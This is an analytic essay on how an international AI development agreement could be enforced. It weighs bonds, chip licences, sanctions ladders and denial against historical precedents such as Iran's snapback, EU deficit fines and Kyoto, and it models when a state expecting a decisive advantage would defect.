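In April 2026 China and Russia apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for the panel, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The dispute also kept the Council from agreeing on chairs for its other committees. By August the delay was the longest of its kind in the Council's history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

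In September the UN's nuclear inspectors referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, while its sanctions committee remained paralysed (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). A week later the United States proposed extending the expert panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted for the proposal, but Russia and China vetoed it (Euronews, 2026, *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions*). By October the United States was seeking a new body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

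Enforcement may also have suffered. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported American accusations that Russia supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in violation of the restored sanctions.

Snapback therefore overcame the veto on imposing sanctions, but Russia and China could still veto the monitoring. An AI agreement should appoint and fund its inspectors before any breach, for a term long enough to outlast a dispute. Snapback's effect on Iran's conduct is harder to judge because Iran was under other pressure. The United States had already restored its own broad sanctions in 2018. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, two months before the Europeans began the snapback process, and attacked Iran again in February 2026.

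### The European Union's fines of zero

European Union rules limit government deficits to 3% of GDP, but in 2003 finance ministers declined to act against France and Germany for exceeding the limit. In 2011, during the euro debt crisis, the Union adopted escalating penalties for countries that use the euro and reversed the voting rule for imposing them. A penalty proposed by the European Commission, the Union's executive, would take effect unless a large majority of governments rejected it within ten days. A country that strayed from its budget plan could have to make an interest-earning deposit of 0.2% of its GDP. If its deficit became excessive, the deposit could stop earning interest, and if the country still failed to act, it could be fined the same amount.

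Spain's deficit in 2015 was 5.1% of GDP, against a target of 4.2%. Portugal's was 4.4% when it should have been below 3%. In July 2016 finance ministers agreed that neither country had taken effective action, so the Commission had to propose a fine. A fine of 0.2% of GDP would have been about €2.2 billion for Spain and about €360 million for Portugal.

But the rules let the Commission reduce a fine if a country gave good reasons or faced exceptional economic circumstances. Both countries asked for leniency, the Commission proposed a fine of zero, and governments accepted this in August. Reversed voting had made the Commission's proposal hard to overturn, but it gave the Commission no reason to propose a painful fine. Britain had voted to leave the Union a month before the proposal, and punishing two countries recovering from severe recessions would have been unpopular.

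Leniency may have been sensible. Portugal's deficit fell to about 2% of GDP in 2016, and Spain's fell below 3% in 2018, although economic growth would have reduced both deficits anyway. Other governments also learned from the decision that the fine was negotiable. Spain did pay a much smaller fine under the 2011 rules, about €19 million, for misreporting a region's health spending, which was an easier breach to establish.

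A 2024 reform provided for fines of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months until a country takes effective action. Four fines at that maximum would equal the one that Spain and Portugal escaped. Smaller fines may be easier to impose, but for AI they would be useful only if they soon rose to much larger sums.

### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period. Over five years, that works out at about 5.4% a year, much like interest on a loan. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 million tonnes would owe 130 million in the next period, and 169 million in the one after if it didn't make up that amount. Countries also negotiated their own limits for each period, so a country in debt could ask for a looser limit to cancel out the penalty.

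*Enforcing the Kyoto Protocol* (2007) concluded that these penalties would bring a violator back into compliance only in exceptional circumstances. Canada was supposed to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above it. Its withdrawal from the protocol took effect on December 15, 2012, 16 days before the first period ended. The final accounts for that period were not due until late 2015, so Canada had plenty of time to leave before anyone could apply the penalty.

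The penalty may not have been Canada's main reason for leaving the Kyoto Protocol. Canada's government had long opposed the protocol, and the United States, Canada's largest trading partner, had never ratified it. Japan and Russia refused emissions limits for the second period but remained members, so a country could avoid further obligations without leaving. This suggests that a penalty should be taken from something the state has already handed over.

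### How the MIRI draft responds to violations

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets short deadlines but does not fix the punishment. A state that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days. If the explanation is unconvincing, an executive council can order an inspection, and the accused state must admit inspectors within 24 hours.

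The weak point is that inspections require consensus on the council. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. If the council finds a violation, the draft allows but does not require it to demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

Protective actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member may take them if it has credible evidence that someone is violating the agreement by trying to build superintelligence. The member does not need the council's permission, but the council reviews the action afterwards. Trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council normally come first, but a member can skip them in an emergency. The other members promise not to retaliate.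 The action must end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped.

Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. But the draft leaves a large gap between a council that the accused state can block and the use of force. Automatic sanctions could fill part of that gap. For example, a state's veto of an inspection on its own territory could trigger the first sanction the next day.

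The draft's terms for leaving are much stricter than anything Canada faced. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, move its large chip clusters out of its territory or permanently disable them.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Computer chips could impose a penalty without any action by customs officers or banks. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip has computed, block computations that break agreed rules, or shut the chip down unless it receives a new operating licence.

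If chip licences lasted two weeks and expired on staggered dates, refusing to renew them would stop half a state's chips within a week and the rest within two. The difficulty is deciding who issues them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, which would prevent abuse because all of them would have to agree before it stopped working. But a great power that broke the agreement could then license its own chips. If every major state had to sign instead, any one of them could shut down its rivals' data centres over an unrelated quarrel.

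To see when an agreement would hold, Aarne and Petrie compare the value of compliance, which they set at 1, with the expected value of starting a race. Let w be the value of winning the race, c the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and r the chance that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing counts as zero, and so does a catastrophe. A state complies if

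w·(1 − c)·r < 1

With w at 1.5 and c at 10%, the agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. The table shows the formula's results for other values.

| Value of winning | Highest safe chance of winning if c is 10% | Highest safe chance of winning if c is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% |

If two equal rivals started racing at the same moment, each would have a 50% chance of winning, so the agreement fails in the bottom row even if the rival responds instantly. In the other rows, a fast response helps because it reduces the defector's head start. Aarne and Petrie also say that a high enough risk of catastrophe would make an agreement stable whatever the defector's odds of winning. They put this threshold at 1/w, but their formula gives 1 − 1/w, which is a third when w is 1.5.

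The model probably makes agreements look somewhat too stable. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a state would presumably rather lose to a human rival than to an AI system that nobody controls, so racing is not as bad an option as it is in the model.

Aarne and Petrie think that verification alone would probably be more stable than chips that enforce rules. If a state secretly found a way to disable the restrictions on its chips, its rival's chips would still obey them, and the cheat could build a long lead. Under an agreement based only on verification, the rival could drop its own restraint as soon as it detected the breach. They make an exception for cases where breaking the rules for even a few hours could be decisive, but they consider such cases implausible at present.

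This argument counts against automatic enforcement only if a defector can defeat the chips on a large scale. If it had to tamper with each chip by hand, the breach would spread slowly and the rival would have time to react.

### Automatic degradation and forged triggers

Patell and Guest suggest that a state could arrange for its own assets to stop working if it broke its word, which they call automatic degradation. In their version, the United States promises not to launch a first strike, and credible evidence of one would trigger a mechanism that locks or damages its AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. One simple form is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres. Unlike an escrow, this arrangement has no outside holder that the defector could frighten or bribe.

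Patell and Guest compare the penalty to snapback and are unsure whether it should include anything like the Council's power to stop the sanctions. A very powerful state might use such a power to escape the penalty, but without it a false alarm could be disastrous. The state might also avoid the penalty by building new AI systems without the switch. They suggest that trying this could itself trigger the penalty, but consider this idea much more speculative.

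A rival would have a strong reason to forge the evidence, because fooling the system would let it disable an opponent's data centres without using force and blame the treaty. The larger the penalty, the surer a government has to be that nobody can do this. If there were a 4% chance that a forged or mistaken trigger would set off a penalty of $1,170 billion, a complying state would expect to lose about $47 billion, more than the $40 billion the agreement is worth to it.

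A defector could also cheat by hiding a real signal. Patell and Guest think that a properly authenticated message may be harder to forge than to block, but that physical sensors may be easier to set off falsely than to silence. An agreement should therefore require independent kinds of evidence, such as power readings and a visit by inspectors, before any penalty that is hard to undo. This makes escalation safer, but waiting for the visit delays it by days.

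### From breach to full penalty

The timeline below shows how fast a well-designed ladder of sanctions might work. Each state has posted a bond and needs two-week licences for its chips. One state begins a secret training run that needs 120 days, and its rival notices unusual power use after 30 days. The deadlines for an explanation and for access come from the MIRI draft, and the rest are invented.

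| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secret run begins |
| 30 | The rival complains |
| 35 | The time for an explanation runs out |
| 36 | Inspectors enter the site |
| 40 | Inspectors report to an independent panel |
| 45 | The panel confirms the breach, licence renewals stop, and the state forfeits a quarter of its bond |
| 59 | The last licences expire, and the state forfeits a second quarter |
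| 73 | The state forfeits a third quarter |
| 87 | The state forfeits the rest, and full trade sanctions begin |

The full penalty arrives 33 days before the run would finish, but it would come too late if the rival first noticed the run after day 63. The licences leave more room for error, since they would stop the run even if the rival complained as late as day 91. However, they would not affect hidden chips made without the lock.

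Equal steps can leave too little of the bond at risk to deter the state from continuing. By day 73 it has lost three-quarters of its bond whatever it does next, so only the threat of losing the last quarter can deter it. In year 4 of the dollar example, that quarter would be about $290 billion, against a temptation of $800 billion. If the first three steps took 5%, 5% and 10% instead, the state would still have $936 billion to lose, which would be enough to outweigh the temptation at a 0.9 chance of collection.

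The next table compares this ladder with the three historical cases. It shows how much the temptation would grow during each delay if it doubled every year, as in the dollar example, or if it grew as fast as the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. That revenue grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, though it is only a rough guide to the temptation.

| Ladder | Delay | Growth if temptation doubles yearly | Growth at the 2026 revenue pace |
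|---|---|---|---|
| Snapback, from notification to sanctions | 30 days | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| The example, from complaint to full penalty | 57 days | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| EU fines, from the end of 2015 to the decision | 7 months | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| Kyoto, from the end of 2012 to the final accounts | 35 months | 7.5 times | Over 200 times |

Growth at the 2026 revenue pace is unlikely to last three years, but even the slower rate would make Kyoto's timetable useless for AI. Snapback looks fast only because its countdown starts with the notification. It took six years from Iran's first breaches in 2019. A temptation to cheat that doubled every year would have grown 64-fold in that time. An AI agreement could avoid this delay by requiring its inspectors to start the countdown as soon as the evidence met a published standard, without waiting for a government to complain.

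## Which penalties still deter when the prize may be decisive

In the last example, the full penalty arrived 33 days before the forbidden training run would have finished. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage might still go ahead, either because it valued the advantage more than everything it had pledged or because it expected to get the pledge back once it had won.

### Three ways a penalty can fail

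The penalty may be too small. If a government thinks dominance is worth $20 trillion, the threat of losing $1 trillion will not stop it, even if the loss is certain. China's entire foreign exchange reserves are worth about a sixth of that amount.

The penalty may be impossible to collect. A winner could refuse to pay, take back its chips by force, or frighten the holder into returning its money. A $30 trillion bond would not deter a government that expected to do any of these.

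The penalty may also come too late, after the defector has the system it wanted. This becomes more likely as algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, twice the rate that Scher and colleagues used. At that rate, a training run that takes 120 days today would take 20 days on the same chips a year from now. It would finish before the rival in the last example, who noticed the run on day 30, knew about it.

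### A model of a state about to dominate

Patell and Guest model a game between State A, which will soon have a decisive advantage, and State B, which fears what A will do with it. An aggressive A would gain V_D from dominating B, while a restrained A would gain nothing. Only A knows which type it is. A first accepts a penalty, m, that it will suffer if it dominates B. B sees the penalty and decides whether to attack before A has the advantage. If B attacks, each side loses c. If B waits and A dominates it, B loses V_B, which is more than c.

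Once an aggressive A has its advantage, dominating B is worth V_D − m and holding back is worth 0. It therefore holds back only if

V_D ≤ m

If the penalty is this large, B has no reason to attack. Both types of A accept the penalty at the start, because refusing would lead to war. The same condition applies when A puts the money in escrow, although A then also loses its deposit if B attacks.

B cannot infer A's intentions from A's acceptance of the penalty. An aggressive A has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it will accept the same penalty and wait. Only an A so aggressive that it would rather fight at once than have an advantage it could not use would refuse. Patell and Guest also find that a loss A takes whatever it does later does not affect its choice between dominating and holding back. A large joining fee for an AI agreement would therefore not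 deter a state from dominating unless complying states got the fee back.

A restrained government may also turn aggressive before the advantage arrives. If B thinks this will happen with probability p, waiting carries an expected loss of p·V_B, so B waits only if p ≤ c/V_B. If war would be a fifth as bad for B as domination, B attacks when it sees more than a 20% chance that the government will turn aggressive. In the model, this risk matters only when the penalty is smaller than V_D, since a larger one would restrain even an aggressive government. Drafters should therefore consider the most aggressive government that could plausibly take office while the agreement lasts.

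### Why a rising state's promise is hard to believe

The model assumes that A pays the penalty even after it has become dominant, and this assumption is the weakest part of any such scheme. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that a rising state would like to guarantee that it will not exploit its future power, and the declining state would like to accept. Both would prefer this to war, but both know that the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates.

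Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) works out how large a shift in power must be to cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the fighting permanently destroys 20% of the benefits. A war now would give the weaker AI developer (the follower) an expected 40 a year.

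Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year, and war would destroy a fifth of them. If AI will soon raise the leader's chance of winning to 90%, the leader will be able to expect 72 a year from fighting, so it will leave the follower no more than 28. A patient follower does better to attack now. If AI will raise the leader's chance only to 70%, the follower can still expect up to 44 a year and has no reason to attack. In general, when war destroys a fraction d of the benefits and both states are very patient, the follower attacks if the leader's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d).

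Nuclear weapons make this kind of war less likely because they make it so destructive. In the example, if war destroyed half of the benefits, the follower would not attack even if the leader were about to become certain of winning. This assumes a later war would be just as destructive. If AI let the leader win later while losing almost nothing, the leader could take nearly everything, and the follower might prefer even a terrible war now.

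A pledge could help, because money already in a holder's account does not depend on the leader's future goodwill. If the follower expects 28 a year from peace and 40 from war, an extra 12 a year would persuade it to wait, provided it could count on the money. But the leader could stop paying once it dominated, so it would have to hand over the full value of the payments beforehand.

Powell also finds that gradual shifts in power are less dangerous than sudden ones. In his model, states bargain over territory that itself brings military strength. They never fight as long as each concession changes the balance only slightly, but a large change, such as when one side gains a mountain pass, can cause a war. This is an argument for raising a limit on AI in small steps, although a small increase in training might bring a large increase in military power.

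### When patience makes defection more attractive

In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, governments that cared more about the future were more likely to comply. When the winner of a contest keeps its gains, caring more about the future can make them less likely to comply. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) showed in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that states may fight even when they understand each other perfectly, because a state that gets ahead today will also do better tomorrow. A state that settles peacefully gives up the chance of a permanent advantage.

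Suppose two equal rivals each get 35 a year from an armed truce. If they fight, each gets 10 in the first year. After that, the winner gets 100 every year and the loser gets nothing.

| Discount factor | Value of the truce to each state | Expected value of fighting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 60 | Truce |
| 0.8 | 175 | 210 | Fight |

The truce is worth less than half of 100 a year because both sides have to keep paying for arms. Powell describes a similar motive for war, when deterring an enemy forever costs more than trying to remove the threat once. A growing bond also makes peace more expensive. If a state could otherwise earn 4% a year on its money, a deposit of $1,170 billion that paid no interest would cost it about $47 billion a year, more than the $40 billion the agreement was worth to it in earlier examples. The holder should therefore invest large deposits and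 pass on the returns.

The people who choose to defect may also gain more than their country does. Powell models a ruling faction that is likelier to stay in power if it fights and wins. Suppose a ruling group controls 90% of the country's wealth while in office and 10% out of office. Its chance of staying in office is 50% if it complies and 90% if it defects and wins. Winning would raise its expected share from 50% to 82%, so the group would gain even if defection cost the country more than a third of its wealth. A bond paid from the national treasury may therefore deter such leaders much less than its size suggests.

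### How large a bond an uncertain prize requires

No government could be certain that defecting would bring it a decisive advantage. Let π be the chance that it does. In that case the defector wins a prize worth V and nobody collects the bond. Otherwise it makes a smaller gain, g, and the holder collects the bond, P, with probability s. The expected value of defecting is then

πV + (1 − π)(g − s·P)

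This is no better than complying, which counts as zero, if

P ≥ (πV/(1 − π) + g)/s

The table uses illustrative values of $20 trillion for V, $0.1 trillion for g and 0.9 for s. The last column shows how much smaller the bond could be if a winner were as likely to lose it as a loser, for example because the holder destroyed the pledged assets as soon as inspectors confirmed the breach.

| Chance of winning the prize | Bond needed if a winner escapes the penalty ($ trillion) | Bond needed if a winner loses it too ($ trillion) |
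|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 22 | 11 |
| 90% | 200 | 20 |

The calculation assumes certain detection and no delay. With the earlier values for both, each bond would be about a third larger.

With the numbers in the table, a bond equal to China's entire foreign exchange reserves would deter a government that saw up to a 13% chance of winning. A bond equal to US reserves, with gold at market price, would be enough up to about 5%, and one equal to China's holdings of US Treasury securities up to 2%. At a 50% chance, the bond would have to be larger than the prize.

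Preventing a winner from escaping the penalty does little to reduce the required bond when the chance of winning is low. At a 10% chance, it reduces the bond by only about a tenth. At even odds, it halves the bond to $11 trillion, which is still far more than any state would pledge. Reducing the chance of winning lowers the bond much more, by almost 90% if the chance falls from 10% to 1%.

The size of the bond therefore depends mainly on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. Two well-informed advisers could easily put it at 1% and 10%, which would imply bonds that differ by a factor of almost eight.

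### Would superintelligence be decisive?

Some prominent people expect AI to give a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicts that states with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those without it, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The case for expecting a decisive advantage is strongest if AI can speed up its own development so much that no one can close a lead of a few months. Deterring a government that put its chance of winning at 50% would take a penalty of $22 trillion, which is more than any bond it could afford.

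Those who doubt that the prize would be decisive point to nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest cite work by Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Coates, and Mitre and colleagues at RAND on the many demanding technical conditions a state would have to meet to safely ignore retaliation. Coates concludes that a decisive advantage is unlikely. If a rival has 600 nuclear warheads and a first strike destroys 99% of them, the six that survive could still kill millions of people. On this view, the chance of winning might be 1% or less, and a bond of about $340 billion would be enough of a deterrent.

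Katzke and Futerman add that slow progress would probably not be decisive, even over a long period. Rivals would see the leader pulling ahead and could interfere, steal its research or build similar systems. Secrecy tight enough to prevent theft might make an attack more likely, because rivals that could not keep up would have more reason to stop the project by force. Katzke and Futerman report that in one war game about a race to build radically transformative AI, the states that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

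A government that mostly doubts defection would bring a decisive advantage can still be hard to deter with a bond. Suppose it gives an 80% chance to the view that defection would win only 1% of the time, and a 20% chance to the view that it would win half the time. Its overall estimate of the chance of winning is then 10.8%, and deterring it would take a bond of about $2.8 trillion.

Katzke and Futerman see the race itself as the main danger. On that view, a smaller bond is enough to deter defection. Suppose defection has a 10% chance of winning the $20 trillion prize. If it also has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a war, that the government considers as bad as the prize is good, the required bond falls from $2.6 trillion to $1.4 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the bond falls to $0.11 trillion, and slightly above 10% no bond is necessary.

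Katzke and Futerman illustrate the race with payoffs in which each state gets 10 if both comply and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should comply if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that the other will. For governments that see the race this way, inspections that provide even moderate reassurance may be worth more than a large deposit.

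But these dangers will not restrain a government that is confident it can control its AI, and a leader who expects to hold concentrated power at home may even welcome it. Shared research on the risks of advanced AI could reduce the temptation by changing what governments believe, though neither side could be sure that the other's public statements matched its private view.

### Making the prize harder to win

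Denial, which takes away the chips, supplies or computing power that a project needs, makes defection less likely to succeed, whereas a forfeited bond makes it more expensive. In the table above, reducing the chance of winning from 10% to 1% deters as much as adding $2.2 trillion to the bond. Denial also takes effect before anyone has won, so it avoids the problem of collecting from a winner.

Several of the penalties described earlier would punish a violator and also take away computing power it needs. A state whose pledged chips are abroad could not use them to finish a forbidden training run after the host country cut off its access, and chips that need regular licences would stop working once those licences lapsed. Forfeiting a cash deposit does much less to stop the run, because the government still has its data centres and researchers.

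A state can also deny itself some uses of powerful AI. Patell and Guest use the engineer Eric Drexler's term "active shields" for weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. If AI-designed weapons could not strike first, winning the race would be worth less. In the example with a 10% chance of winning, lowering the prize from $20 trillion to $5 trillion would reduce the bond from $2.6 trillion to about $0.7 trillion.

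Such weapons would need a reliable way to detect whether an attack had begun, and each side would have reason to feed false signals to the other's weapons or its own. Patell and Guest think a simpler restriction, such as preventing a weapon from working inside a rival's territory, might be easier to verify. Rivals would also have to know that no unrestricted weapons existed. An AI system that refused to design a first-strike weapon could still do general research that helped someone else design one, or help build a successor without that restriction.

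The harshest form of denial is sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks and others, describes a situation in which states hold back because rivals would disable any AI project that threatened to dominate them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say this can be stable only if states can see and sabotage each other's projects. Both conditions probably hold while advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but this could change. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high.

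In research introduced by Political Violence at a Glance, Debs and Monteiro argue that most of the large, fast shifts in power that can cause wars come from deliberate military investment. The threat of an attack may deter an investment that rivals can see. If the investment is hidden, a state may try to finish a weapon before its rivals find out, and they may attack on suspicion alone. Good inspections would therefore expose defectors and also protect complying states from attacks based on mistaken suspicion.

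### How long denial could work

Denial works only while a defector needs more chips than it can keep or hide. Recent evidence suggests that a defector needs fewer chips than many people thought. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some of the most capable models in the world. Outside estimates had typically been too high.

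backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because unmonitored chips may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user replied that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's models but not all, so the strongest may have needed more.

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations would take about 24,000 H100s running for 120 days. The next table shows how the number of chips would fall if the computation needed for the same capability kept falling sixfold each year. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

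The last column applies a test that Aarne and Petrie propose for catching chips with disabled safeguards. Inspectors would closely examine one in every 1,000 finished chips, chosen at random. If a state had tampered with 1,000 chips, inspectors would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of them. The column assumes a defector tampers with exactly as many chips as it needs.

| Years from now | H100s needed for 120 days | Power needed (megawatts) | Chance that inspectors examine a tampered chip |
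|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24,000 | 34 | Over 99% |
| 1 | 4,000 | 5.6 | 98% |
| 2 | 670 | 0.9 | 49% |
| 3 | 110 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 4 | 19 | 0.03 | 2% |

After four years the project would need about 19 chips, close to the 16 that Scher and colleagues' draft would allow outside monitored sites. By then, intelligence agencies could not expect to find it by looking for unusual power use.

A model as capable as those of 2026 would not be decisive, since companies already sell such models. Suppose a decisive system would need 1,000 times as much computation as one of these models with today's methods. Training it would take about 24 million H100s for 120 days now, 670,000 in two years and 19,000 in four, as methods improve. If limits on research slowed that improvement to threefold a year, the project would still need about 300,000 chips after four years. Restricting research may therefore do more to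 preserve denial than restricting chip sales, though inspectors would find research limits much harder to verify.

#### Chips a state already has

A state cut off from new chips could stay competitive for a while with its old ones. The capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to *AI scaling*, a page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. At that pace, if the largest site stopped growing, it would have about 9% of the capacity of the new largest site after two years. But the state would fall behind only if other states kept building, and an agreement might have stopped them.

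A government could also take over chips that its companies use for other work. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Even with the AI labs at Google and Meta included, the total was probably under half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If a project that used a quarter of a country's chips suddenly received all of them, its capacity would quadruple. That equals 14 months of growth at the pace of the record data centres, so a cutoff might take more than a year to offset the takeover.

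This would help the United States more than China, since most of the world's AI computing power is on American soil. China has more experience of doing without imports. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Chinese chips, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site. If the record capacity continued to double every seven months, the Huawei site would be about 27 months behind. Export controls have probably contributed to the gap, but they have not stopped China from building large AI data centres.

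Cutting off chips would also directly affect only part of a state's AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, guesses that better algorithms account for 60% to 80% of overall AI progress. A chip shortage would slow work on algorithms too, because researchers need chips to test them. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

#### Secret sites and misreported work

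A defector may not need a secret building if it can misreport what its declared chips are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies record the purpose of every job on their chips, so that auditors can check how much computing power goes into making AI more capable. They think companies could cheat the basic method too easily for it to verify a real slowdown. They argue that with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even when companies had strong reasons to deceive them.

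An audit with a 6% error would be impressively accurate, but it could still miss many chips. Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. If a state could misreport 6% of that capacity, it would have the equivalent of 120,000 H100s, five times as many as are needed in the example to train a model like this year's. An audit with the same percentage error therefore protects less as the number of chips grows and the computation needed for a dangerous model falls.

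One response would be to limit what models can do rather than how much computation goes into them. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to pace themselves partly by how well a newly trained model predicts text. This measure would reflect better algorithms, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. It also requires access to the model, which a government with a secret project would not provide.

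### How the penalties compare

The table below compares the instruments on each of the three failures. The time limits are rough judgments that assume the temptation to break the agreement doubles every year and algorithms keep improving quickly.

| Instrument | Could it be large enough? | Could a winner escape it? | Would it come in time? | How long it might hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bond with top-ups | Only if the chance of a decisive win is small | Yes, by seizing the money or replacing it | Yes, if inspectors find the breach early | Four or five years at most |
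| Chips held abroad | Possibly, because losing them also makes winning less likely | Not if the host destroys them first | Yes, within hours of a ruling | Two to four years, while the chips at home are too few |
| Economic dependence | Rarely | Yes, if AI replaces the imports | Usually not, because of stockpiles | Two or three years for rare earths |
| Automatic sanctions | Rarely | Yes | Only if the project takes longer than the ladder | Perhaps months once a short run is enough |
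| Chips that need licences | Yes, if the project depends on them | No, if they stop before it wins | Yes, within days or weeks | Two to four years, until unlocked chips are enough |
| Refusing to supply new chips | Possibly, if the project still needs them | No, if it fails for lack of chips | Slowly, because installed chips keep working | One to three years |

The best design depends on how likely the governments think a decisive win is. If both put the chance at about 1%, a cash bond of a few hundred billion dollars could deter cheating, and speed would matter more than the size of the bond. The bond's holder would need the full sum before the temptation to cheat rose, and inspectors would need to find a forbidden training run within weeks.

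At around 10%, a bond held only in cash would take most of China's reserves and exceed those of the United States. A smaller bond could be enough if each state also kept a large share of its chips abroad or under licence, because a defector would lose part of the computing power it needed and be less likely to win. The bond would also deter smaller breaches that a state could complete with its remaining chips.

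If a government believes it has an even chance of winning, no pledge is likely to deter it. The other parties would have to stop the project through licences that expired within days, inspectors already inside the largest data centres and, as a last resort, sabotage. Even then they would probably gain only a few years, and fewer if the agreement left research on algorithms unrestricted.
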